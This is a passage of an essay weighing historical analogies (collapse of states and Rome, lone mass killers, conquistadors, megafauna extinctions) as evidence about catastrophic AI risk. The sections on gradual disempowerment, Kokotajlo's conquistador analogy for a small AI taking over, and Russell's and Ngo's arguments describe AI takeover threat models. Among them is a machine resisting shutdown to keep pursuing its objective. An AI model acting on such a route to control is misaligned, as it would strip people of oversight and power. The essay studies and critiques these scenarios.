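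Suppose a society has 100 households that each need one unit of food a year. A household grows 1 unit alone or 1.5 units under an official's direction. Each official comes from one of the households, can direct ten others and grows nothing. The first nine officials raise the harvest from 100 units to 136. The tenth lowers it to 135, because no undirected households are left to improve, and each one after that lowers it by another 1.5 units. If the society appoints a new official after every bad year and never dismisses any, it eventually makes shortages worse. With 34 officials, it grows only 99 units even in a good year.

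*A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a similar process with a network of 400 labourers and random shocks. Whenever energy per head fell too low, one labourer permanently became an administrator. Collapse became more likely as the administration grew, though higher productivity or movement between the two roles could prevent it. The simulation shows that Tainter's mechanism is coherent, but Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how complexity changed in real societies. They note that American regulations grew by about 2,500 pages a year between 1950 and 2000, but a page count doesn't show whether the benefits of new rules were falling.

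### Rival elites and rising inequality

Peter Turchin's explanation centres on competition among the rich. In *Secular Cycles* (2009), he and the historian Sergey Nefedov argue that population growth in a farming society makes labour cheap and land expensive. Landowners prosper, and more people come to expect high office than there are offices to fill. Meanwhile the state has more soldiers and officials to pay, and struggles to tax the elites whose support it needs. A lost war or a bad harvest can then bankrupt the government, and disappointed members of the elite can lead the poor against it. *Simulating Society Transitions* describes secular cycles as swings between population growth and instability.

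England before its civil war is a standard example. Its population roughly doubled between the 1520s and 1640, while real wages fell. In 1640 Charles I had to recall Parliament because he couldn't pay for a war with Scotland, and civil war began two years later. But the Scottish war had started over a prayer book that Charles chose to impose, so a different king might have avoided that particular crisis.

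Turchin and Nefedov trace the pattern through eight cycles in England, France, Russia and ancient Rome. They chose the cases and decided where each cycle began and ended, which makes a good fit easier to find. In 2010, Turchin predicted that the United States would become less stable around 2020, and protests and riots did increase. One successful forecast is some evidence for the theory, but many other theories also predict unrest in an unequal country.

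Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, treats inequality as central to collapse. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he calls large states built on domination "Goliaths". According to Dear Crisis' *Metacrisis Salon #9*, a summary of one of his talks, they need resources rulers can seize, weapons rulers can monopolise, and land people can't easily leave. Audible's *Goliath's Curse (and the Agents of Doom!)*, a listing for a podcast about the book, describes how such states grow more unequal, extract more from their subjects and make more self-interested decisions. This makes them brittle, and eventually a shock brings them down.

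In *Give Us Equality or Give Us Death?*, Carrington (2025) reports that Kemp, who draws on 5,000 years of history, told the Guardian that "self-termination is most likely" for today's societies. But nearly all large premodern states were unequal, including ones that lasted for many centuries, so the theory needs evidence that states became more likely to fall as their inequality rose. Kemp's explanation is also not purely structural, since he has argued that a small number of governments and companies create most of today's catastrophic risk.

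### Do states become fragile with age?

If problems build up inside states, older states should be more likely to fall. In 2023 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states*. Their main database covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800. A second database of 291 societies gave similar results, according to a review of the study on the website Resilience.

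Scheffer and his colleagues used survival analysis, a method from medical research on death rates, to estimate the chance that a state of a given age would end in the next year. Average lifespans don't show whether this risk changes with age. Schunck and colleagues put the median lifespan of premodern societies at around 200 years, but a constant risk of 0.35 percent a year would produce the same median. Scheffer's team found that the risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, allowing some states to last for millennia.

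The measured risk of collapse could level off even if old states keep ageing. If some states are sturdier than others from the start, the fragile ones fall first, which lowers the measured risk among the older states that remain. A rise in risk with age is therefore good evidence of ageing, unless the data miss many short-lived states. A state that lasted only five years may have left too few traces to enter a database, which would make young states look safer than they were.

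Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers". That supports a structural view of why states end, though we can't tell from the age pattern whether Tainter, Turchin or Kemp has the right mechanism. In a University of Exeter release, Scheffer warns that modern societies can't expect to be immune. But the study counts the end of states, and a state can end through a coup that kills hardly anyone.

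### The fall of the western Roman Empire

Rome is one of Tainter's main examples. While Rome was expanding, plunder paid for its wars, and after seizing Macedonia's treasury in 167 BC it stopped taxing its citizens' property. Once conquest slowed, emperors had to fund a standing army from yearly taxes, mostly on farming. When taxes fell short, they put less silver in the coins, and by about 270 the main silver coin was less than 5 percent silver. Diocletian and his successors restored order with a larger army and bureaucracy, which required heavier taxes. In Tainter's account, these taxes left farmers with few reserves and little reason to defend the empire.

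Vandals and other groups crossed the Rhine around the end of 406. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, and with it the richest provinces of the western Roman Empire. The western government could then afford fewer soldiers, so it lost more land and the taxes that came from it. In 476 the general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy.

Archaeological evidence has weakened part of Tainter's case, because it suggests that farms in many provinces prospered in the fourth century despite the taxes. The historian Peter Heather puts more weight on the Huns, who drove other peoples towards the Roman frontier. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* also looks for a cause in how complex societies interact with less complex neighbours. The eastern half of the empire had a similar bureaucracy and survived until 1453, so a costly administration can't have been enough to destroy the western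 half.

Individual decisions mattered too. In 468 the two halves of the Roman empire sent a huge fleet to retake Africa, and Vandal fire ships destroyed much of it. A better commander might have recovered Africa's taxes and kept the western state alive for decades. Slow structural changes explain the west's vulnerability better than they explain the timing of its fall.

### Did people die, or did a state end?

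Matthew White, who thought chaos was deadlier than tyranny, attributed 7 million deaths to the fall of the Western Roman Empire between 395 and 455. That would be about 3.5 percent of the roughly 200 million people then alive, but spread over sixty years. The city of Rome shrank from at least half a million people around 400 to fewer than 100,000 by the middle of the sixth century. Many residents moved away, partly because free grain no longer came from Africa.

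Long population declines are poor evidence of mass death. A population that halves over two centuries shrinks by about 0.35 percent a year, which takes only 43.5 deaths and 40 births per 1,000 people each year. The Plague of Justinian, which arrived 65 years after Odoacer's coup, probably killed far more people than the fall of the western Roman government did.

Other collapses, such as the fall of China's Ming dynasty, were much deadlier, but Steinhardt already counts the Ming victims as war deaths. A separate category for collapse would therefore add little to the argument that most mass death had structural causes.

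Some scholars doubt that "collapse" is the right word. The historian Peter Brown describes the end of Roman rule as part of a long transformation, in which Christianity, Roman law and much local life continued under new rulers. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, makes a similar case about the Maya. Many of their southern cities emptied in the ninth century, but other cities grew in the north, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

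Bryan Ward-Perkins replied to the gentler view of Rome's collapse in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). Good pottery, tiled roofs and coins became scarce across much of the west and almost disappeared in Britain. Cattle also got smaller. The two views are partly compatible, since a language or religion can survive an economic disaster.

Survivors may also have gained from escaping the old state's taxes and landlords. Donald, in *Collapse for the 99%*, summarizes Kemp as concluding that collapse has historically benefited the 99 percent. Human skeletons offer some support for this in Rome's case. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten found in a 2005 study that Europeans grew taller in the fifth and sixth centuries, after centuries of little change under the empire. Height is a reasonable sign of childhood diet and health, and with fewer people to feed, each person could have had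 more land and meat. But the average leaves out those who died young, and migration from the north could account for some of the increase. Millions may also have died in this period, so the claim that collapse benefited the 99 percent is too strong.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which institutions may keep running smoothly but stop serving people. One of them, David Krueger, thinks most existential risk from AI is structural. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human workers. In the United States, wages equal about 60 percent of economic output and consumer spending about 70 percent.

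The process would begin with ordinary competition. A company replaces workers with AI because its rivals are doing so, and its managers let AI make decisions that it can make faster. As jobs disappear, people lose their income and the power to strike. The government taxes AI companies instead of workers, so it has less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. It can also automate its police and army, which removes the people who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

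Culture could change in the same way. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, because it needed human believers to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter what it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another, for example when companies use their profits to lobby against limits on automation.

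The obvious remedies may only replace one problem with another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that makes up for the lost wages, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction even if no person or AI system wanted it.

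*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that people may lose the ability to take back control. Each time an institution bypasses human judgment to save money, fewer people have the expertise to question the next decision. People may keep their votes and official titles long after they stop making the real decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or other income that requires little from most citizens. Their governments can buy the support of soldiers and elites while ignoring everyone else. But researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over long periods and found that relying more on oil or minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Many oil states have also paid for generous public services,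 so the precedent is better evidence that citizens lose political influence when governments don't need them than that they die.

Being needed for labour has also given people little protection. Caribbean sugar planters depended completely on enslaved workers, yet worked so many of them to death that they kept importing replacements. Rulers and owners who depended on workers had a reason to maintain a workforce, but not to treat any particular worker well.

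### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that slows it down, such as protest or regulation. Real technological change has provoked both. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have gone on strike over AI more recently. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

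This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline. But the textile workers lost, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI removed that need, resistance would have to succeed early, through laws passed while workers still had bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that automated surveillance and policing could stop later protests before they grew.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, questions whether everyone would lose power. When wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the companies and machines, so Davidson expects extreme inequality but not the disempowerment of everyone. He can't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control, especially if honest AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that the disempowerment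 of everyone despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

His objection seems strong against the claim that nobody would remain in charge. It is less reassuring for people who own nothing, and ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. If he is right, competition would disempower most people but leave a small group whose aims would determine what happens to everyone else.

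### Many small failures and one trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes a route to AI catastrophe that looks more like past collapses. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock brings it down. She contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, which a single superintelligent system causes directly.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given hackers new ways to attack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

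This resembles the pattern Scheffer and Kohler describe, in which fragility builds up before a shock. The shock is agential if someone orders the cyberattack, though a healthier society might survive the same attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier collapses neither killed everyone nor prevented recovery. She replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted trade. The example shows that a disruption can spread worldwide, but not that societies can't recover from it. Countries can also use these connections to send help, such as vaccines and food aid, but in a worldwide breakdown no unaffected region would be left to send it.

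Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, such a collapse would be existential only if people lost the capacity to build any viable civilisation. Recovery would not have to restore today's institutions. Western Europe recovered in this sense after Rome fell, and no known collapse has ended that capacity for humanity as a whole. Kasirzadeh's scenario needs a further explanation of why scattered survivors could not rebuild.

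### Exit, outsiders and the need for labour

Past collapses happened within limits that a worldwide AI-run system might not have. Rome's fall left Persia, India and China standing. Subjects of a failing state could often move to a neighbouring state or to land beyond any government's reach, and rulers who demanded too much of them lost taxpayers and recruits. Kemp's point about land that people can't leave suggests why being able to move matters, and people under a worldwide system would have nowhere to go.

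These differences make past collapses a poor basis for forecasting. No earlier state could run without people, so we can infer little about the chance that AI will push people out of economies and governments from the rate at which premodern states ended. The resemblance between a fragile empire and Kasirzadeh's fragile world of 2040 also doesn't show how likely her scenario is.

The record could also make the danger look milder than it is. Collapse often ended oppressive states, and Kulveit and colleagues count this as one of the old limits, because systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually fell apart. The *Metacrisis Salon* summary likewise names lock-in, not collapse, as the danger. When Rome's western government lost its soldiers and taxes, it disappeared, but most of its subjects survived. A government with automated farms, factories and guards could stay in power even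 if its subjects starved.

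## Why has no lone agent caused mass death?

Rulers have always depended on other people, and so has anyone who wanted to kill on a large scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks this explains why history has no lone mass killers on the scale of a war. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 post on the blog The Technium that he later revised, he claims that one person's power to kill has not grown over time. He thinks someone acting alone today can kill several hundred people at most, about as many as someone could have killed 2,000 years ago with fire or by sinking a boat.

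He argues that killing more people at once is more complicated and so takes more helpers, and that the more helpers a killer has to recruit, the more likely some are to refuse or try to stop the plan.

### A few hundred deaths

Kelly had little evidence at first. He had asked weapons experts but, as he admitted in the earlier version of his Technium post, had not searched records of mass murders. In the revised post, he says that nobody on Wikipedia's long list of rampage killers killed more than 100 people. That limit is too low, but his broader estimate of hundreds holds up.

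| Event | Deaths | People involved | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arson at a New York nightclub, 1990 | 87 | 1 | 87 |
| Truck attack in Nice, 2016 | 86 | 1 | 86 |
| Arson on the Daegu subway, South Korea, 2003 | 192 | 1 | 192 |
| Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | 149 | 1 | 149 |
| EgyptAir Flight 990, 1999 | 216 | 1 | 216 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | about 3,000 | 19 | about 160 |
| Atomic bombs on Japan, 1945 | 100,000–400,000 | 130,000 | 1–3 |

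DW (2025) calls the Nice attack the deadliest of its kind. The figures for the two flights leave out the co-pilots blamed for the crashes. American investigators blamed the EgyptAir crash on the co-pilot, but Egypt blames a mechanical fault. Groups have killed more people, though seldom thousands. Johnston's list of the worst terrorist attacks includes a 2017 truck bombing in Mogadishu that killed 587 people and a 1978 theatre fire in Abadan, Iran, that killed 477.

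Nobody kept comparable records in the ancient world, so the claim that the limit has stayed the same for 2,000 years is a guess. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) takes the opposite view, that new technologies let criminals harm people anywhere and in large numbers. One of its examples is a man in California who used malware to spy on and blackmail women and girls. Software lets one person reach many victims, but this example involves no deaths.

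Kelly divides the deaths from the atomic bombs by the 130,000 people whom the Manhattan Project employed, so the figures depend on counting the people who built the bombs. But once the weapon existed, the crew of twelve that bombed Hiroshima could kill tens of thousands of people in a morning.

The project also counts against Kelly's second reason. Most of its workers didn't know what they were making, so they couldn't object to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but kept working after Germany's defeat. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area, but the government ignored him. Needing many helpers protects people only if the helpers understand the plan, oppose it and have some way to stop it.

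### Why dictators need other people

As The Technium points out, even Hitler and Mao needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. In March 1945 Hitler ordered Germany's own bridges, factories and power stations destroyed. Many officials, officers and industrialists evaded the order, and much of the infrastructure survived. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped firing on demonstrators and changed sides. The dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled the same day, and soldiers shot him three days later.

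Such refusals are rare in the worst atrocities. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen who were ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting started, but most kept killing, and the battalion eventually shot at least 38,000 people. That is about 76 deaths for each man, no more than a lone attacker can cause, and Hitler's power came from having many such battalions.

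A person who refuses alone can expect to be replaced and, in many dictatorships, punished. Refusal threatens a ruler only when many people expect one another to refuse, and secret police make that hard to coordinate. The need for helpers therefore restrains a dictator much less than Kelly's argument implies.

Governments can also arrange the cooperation in advance. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's approval, and the officers who would carry it out have trained to do so within minutes. They could still refuse, but they would have very little time to decide. Heads of nuclear states are therefore probably closer than anyone else to being lone agents. Only about a hundred people have ever held such a position, so the absence of a nuclear war started by one of them is weak evidence of what a less carefully chosen group would do.

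### Ambition without the means

A few groups have wanted to destroy civilisation. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to drive humanity extinct or cause a global collapse in the near to medium term, because the ambition of such groups has far exceeded their capability.

The main example of a group that tried to cause mass death is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe he had to bring about the apocalypse. The cult had money, trained scientists and thousands of members, and it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult wanted a world war, but its attack killed fewer people than many lone arsonists have.

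Most terrorists do not want to cause mass death. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that their goals usually require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted a united Ireland, which it could not have achieved by ending civilisation. People who do want a catastrophe may have different aims. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few, so a method that left the planet uninhabitable would not have served its aim.

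Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity, but they take some comfort from how hard it would be to do alone. A group would have to agree on that goal, and few ideologies could persuade several people to help end the world. The candidates they name are a belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin, an extreme environmentalism that treats humans as a disease, and a version of utilitarianism in which only reducing suffering matters. They know of no violent group that has adopted the third.

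Terrorists might also get others to do the killing. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention a crude assassination that starts a war between great powers, which takes little skill but depends heavily on circumstances. The obvious precedent is Gavrilo Princip's murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in 1914. Princip didn't have to recruit the armies that fought the First World War. But he couldn't have predicted or controlled what the governments did, and a similar murder in a calmer year might not have started a war.

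### Motive and capability

The absence of lone agents from the record could mean that nobody wanted to cause mass death, or that nobody who wanted to was able to. To separate these, let N be the number of people, m the chance that a person has the motive, and c the chance that a person with the motive also has the capability. The expected number of people who both want to cause mass death and can do it is

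N × m × c

If one person in ten million wanted to cause mass death, there would be 800 such people in a population of 8 billion. If none of them had the capability, the historical record would look the same as if nobody wanted to. If 1 percent of the 800 had the capability, 8 people could cause mass death.

If 8 capable people were expected and each person's case was independent, the chance of there being none would be e⁻⁸, or about 0.03 percent. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the expected number, which is the number of motivated people (m) times the fraction who are capable (c), is small. At 95 percent confidence, it rules out an expected number above about 3. That means fewer than about 0.4 percent were capable if there were 800 motivated people, or fewer than about 0.04 percent if there were 8,000. We can't tell from the record which is right, because any value of m is consistent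 with it if c is low enough. Nor can we conclude that motivated people would be harmless if they became capable.

The history of airliners shows that a clean record before a technology exists is weak evidence of what people will do with it. In 1900 no pilot had killed 200 people by crashing a plane, because no plane could carry that many. Airliners later carried hundreds of people, and investigators have attributed at least five fatal crashes of passenger flights since 1982 to deliberate acts by pilots. If half a million people worked as airline pilots in that time, that is one in 100,000, even though airlines screen their pilots. A suicidal pilot is very different from someone who wants to end the world, so this rate isn't an estimate of m for mass death.

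*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise attributes the rarity of bioterrorist attacks mostly to technological limits. It suggests that many people would be motivated to carry them out if the means were widely available. Aum's failure fits the first claim, but the second is harder to support because people who never had the means left no evidence of what they would have done.

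Capability also depends on how many difficult steps an attack requires. *Who Should We Fear More* models this with many weak actors and a few powerful ones that are more likely to complete each step. Suppose, for illustration, that one government and 10,000 individuals attempt the same attack, and that the government succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and each individual 20 percent. With ten steps, the government has a 35 percent chance of completing them all, and the expected number of successful individuals is 0.001. With five, the government's chance rises to 59 percent and the expected number of successful individuals to 3.2. Reducing the number of steps therefore changes the likely culprit from a state to a lone person, even if nobody's motives change.

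Accidents don't require a motive. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a button that would destroy the world and a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. The closest real case may be the 1977 influenza epidemic, which many scientists think came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one estimate it killed about 700,000 people, less than 0.02 percent of humanity. If those scientists are right, a small number of people unintentionally started an epidemic that killed far more people than any lone attacker has.

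### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from household materials. Whatever punishment governments threatened, some people would have used the bombs out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, so no single person would have needed to destroy civilisation alone.

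Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which today would mean over 8,000 people. He argues that reducing their number would help surprisingly little. Suppose that a catastrophe means the death of 15 percent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people. If a new technology let each attacker kill 1 million people, a catastrophe would take 1,200 attackers, and if each could kill 100 million, it would take 12. Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent neither catastrophe if everyone left in it acted. He guesses that halving it would cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 percent.

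One objection is that the figure of one in a million is only a guess. Almost anyone can get a truck or start a fire, yet attacks that kill dozens of people remain rare, which suggests that few people are ready to act on a wish to kill many others. This is a reason to doubt high estimates, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, because someone who wants to end the world might have no interest in killing 86 strangers.

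People who want to cause mass death may also be less capable of it. A wish to destroy everything might last a few hours in someone with a severe mental illness, while a difficult project could take years of patient work. Isolated and unstable people are probably worse than average at such work. In the calculation above, this would make c lower for people with the motive than for everyone else. The objection is convincing for difficult attacks but much less so for easy ones, as the pilots show.

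Kelly accepts that superhuman AI might replace the hundreds of helpers a lone villain would otherwise need, but he argues in The Technium that society could use the same AI to identify such people and stop them. This adds a fourth number to the calculation, the chance that defenders fail. If 8 people are capable and defenders stop 99 percent of attempts, the expected number of successes is 0.08. If all 800 become capable and the defences stay the same, the expected number rises to 8. To prevent that rise, defences have to improve as fast as capability spreads.

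Defenses may not always stop a lone agent, because some weapons are much easier to use than to stop. Kallenborn and Ackerman recall the Irish Republican Army's remark that it had to be lucky only once, while its enemies had to be lucky all the time. Bostrom thinks only extremely effective preventive policing would work against the easiest and most destructive technologies, and he imagines everyone wearing a device that films them continuously. He leaves open whether technologies that easy and destructive can be discovered. He also says little about the dangers of the surveillance, which could give a dictator the control over his helpers that earlier dictators lacked.

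Bostrom describes other dangers besides lone attackers. In one, a technology gives powerful states a strong incentive to strike first. In another, millions of people each do a little damage because they benefit from it. He observes that a handful of people able to launch a nuclear strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million such people would choose to. The situation becomes alarming when ordinary motives, such as fear of a rival, favour launching. His argument is therefore a reason to worry about structural causes while few people have the means of mass destruction, and about lone agents too if many people get them.

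### Cortés and Pizarro

The nearest historical exceptions are small forces that overthrew empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses these conquests, along with the Portuguese seizure of Indian Ocean ports under Afonso de Albuquerque, to argue that a small AI could take over large parts of the world without overwhelming technology. He disputes the idea that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined.

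The Spaniards' weapons were better but didn't make them invincible. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a 2020 talk, Kokotajlo says their early guns took two minutes to reload and they mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he had ranked steel armour and horses above guns, though with only 20 percent confidence. A critic thought he underrated horses, because Europeans had taken centuries to learn how infantry could stop a cavalry charge and the Incas had no time to learn. Kokotajlo attributes much of the Spaniards' remaining advantage to experience, since they had conquered other peoples before and their opponents had never met anyone like them.

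Other critics said that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, soon after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out. In Peru an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war over the succession left the Incas divided. Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption" in response, then withdrew the limit after reading three histories. His best reply is that the Portuguese succeeded in Asia without help from disease. But they took ports and sea routes, not large inland empires, so their success doesn't show that Cortés or Pizarro could have won against healthy and united opponents.

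Local allies mattered at least as much. Kokotajlo estimates that 98 percent of Cortés's army was native. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory wins more allies for the next battle. One commenter on the talk added that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and sought allies against the strongest local power. The Spaniards also left much of the existing government in place and ruled through local elites.

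The three cases can't show how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo chose them for having succeeded, though he says he knows of few comparable failures. Perhaps a dozen other Spanish expeditions wandered the Americas and found little, and some of their members starved, but they had no third empire on the scale of the Aztecs' or the Incas' to attack.

Cortés was also not responsible for mass death in the way the commander of an extermination would be. He didn't plan the two Mexican epidemics on Steinhardt's list, and by most accounts smallpox reached the mainland with a second Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him. The governor had backed two expeditions to the Mexican coast before Cortés sailed, so the disease would almost certainly have come without Cortés, though the Aztec empire might have lasted longer.

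Both conquerors had many allies, so neither was a lone agent, but their success still weakens the claim that the need for cooperation keeps small groups harmless. Kallenborn and Ackerman assume that members of a group usually need similar motives to act together. But Cortés didn't need his most important allies, the people of Tlaxcala, to seek the three centuries of Spanish rule in Mexico that followed. They helped him because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs.

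## What do extinctions caused by humans show?

Some writers on AI think the fate of large animals is a better guide to the danger than any war or famine. Both sides in every recorded war were human, so neither was far more intelligent than the other, and Cortés needed thousands of local allies to defeat the Aztecs. The hunters who spread across North America needed no such help against mammoths. Many animals met a much more capable species, and a large share of them died out, though nobody seems to have set out to exterminate them. If AI systems come to surpass people by as much, a superhuman agent could cause a catastrophe regardless of what caused past wars.

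### Gorillas and the second species

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because none has done so yet hardly deserves a reply. He looks instead at what happened to another species. In *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and asks whether people could stay in control of a world that contained machines much more intelligent than themselves.

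Kevin Kelly, who doubted that lone villains could kill on a large scale, has also argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but this has not protected them from humans.

In Russell's argument, a machine could harm people without hating them. A machine with a fixed objective would resist being switched off because it couldn't achieve the objective afterwards. It might understand that its best plan would hurt people, but the harm wouldn't count against the plan unless the designers had made avoiding harm part of the objective. Hunters likewise knew that they were killing mammoths, but presumably did it mainly for the meat.

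Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, sets out a fuller version in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can.) He worries that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. His claim is that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
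2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

The conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* gives three reasons for the middle steps: many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, some of the resulting goals will be larger in scope than the training tasks, and human desires are too complex for the existing methods of shaping an AI's goals. Ngo often compares AI development with human evolution. He accepts that the two aren't fully analogous, but thinks humans are the best example we have of general intelligence.

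The fate of large animals is relevant mainly to Ngo's last claim, that greater ability leads to control. It is much less relevant to whether AIs would have conflicting goals, because evolution made animals compete for food and space, whereas developers choose what to train an AI to do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the second-species argument the most succinct case for AI risk, but "very far from airtight logic".

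### Which animals disappeared

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, Australia and the Americas lost most of their kinds of large land animal, while Eurasia and Africa lost a smaller share. Researchers call these animals megafauna and, when they define the term, usually set the minimum weight at 44 or 45 kilograms. In 2004 the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and his colleagues counted the genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals that each continent had lost.

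| Region | Large-mammal genera lost | When most of the losses came | When modern humans arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 21% | Scattered | Evolved there |
| Eurasia | 35% | About 50,000–10,000 years ago | By about 45,000 years ago in the north |
| Australia | 88% | About 50,000–40,000 years ago | At least 50,000 years ago |
| North America | 72% | About 13,000–11,000 years ago | At least 15,000 years ago |
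| South America | 83% | About 13,000–8,000 years ago | At least 14,000 years ago |

The losses were worst among the biggest animals. Of 57 plant-eating species that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. Very few small species died out in the same period.

In their review *Late Quaternary Extinctions* (2006), Paul Koch and Barnosky found that slow-breeding animals had suffered badly whatever their size, which fits hunting well and is hard to explain by climate change alone. They concluded that people caused extinctions in many places, through hunting and perhaps by altering habitats, but that fewer species would have died out worldwide if the climate had not been changing at the same time. They rejected the simpler account in which hunters swept across each continent and killed everything soon after they arrived.

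The evidence that people caused these extinctions is partly about timing. Most of these animals had survived earlier ice ages, and the losses came at different times on different continents, often after people had spread there. Africa's animals may have done better because they had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. The evidence that the climate was responsible is strongest in the Americas, where many of the losses coincided with the end of the last ice age. Archaeologists have also found convincing signs of hunting for only a few of North America's extinct genera.

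Later studies haven't ended the dispute. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compared extinctions on five landmasses with the climate and the dates of human arrival, and found that models using both explained the pattern best. Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014) found that extinctions were heaviest where humans and their relatives had arrived most recently and climate had only a weak effect.

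*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers published since 1959. The main cause given for the extinctions was people in 23 percent of the papers, climate in another 23 percent, and a mixture in 20 percent. Most of the rest gave no main cause. Researchers' answers depended a good deal on their field. Those writing in ecology journals blamed people in 36 percent of papers and climate in 17 percent, while those writing in journals on the geology and climate of the period blamed people in 15 percent and climate in 31 percent. Most archaeology papers gave neither people nor climate alone as the main cause.

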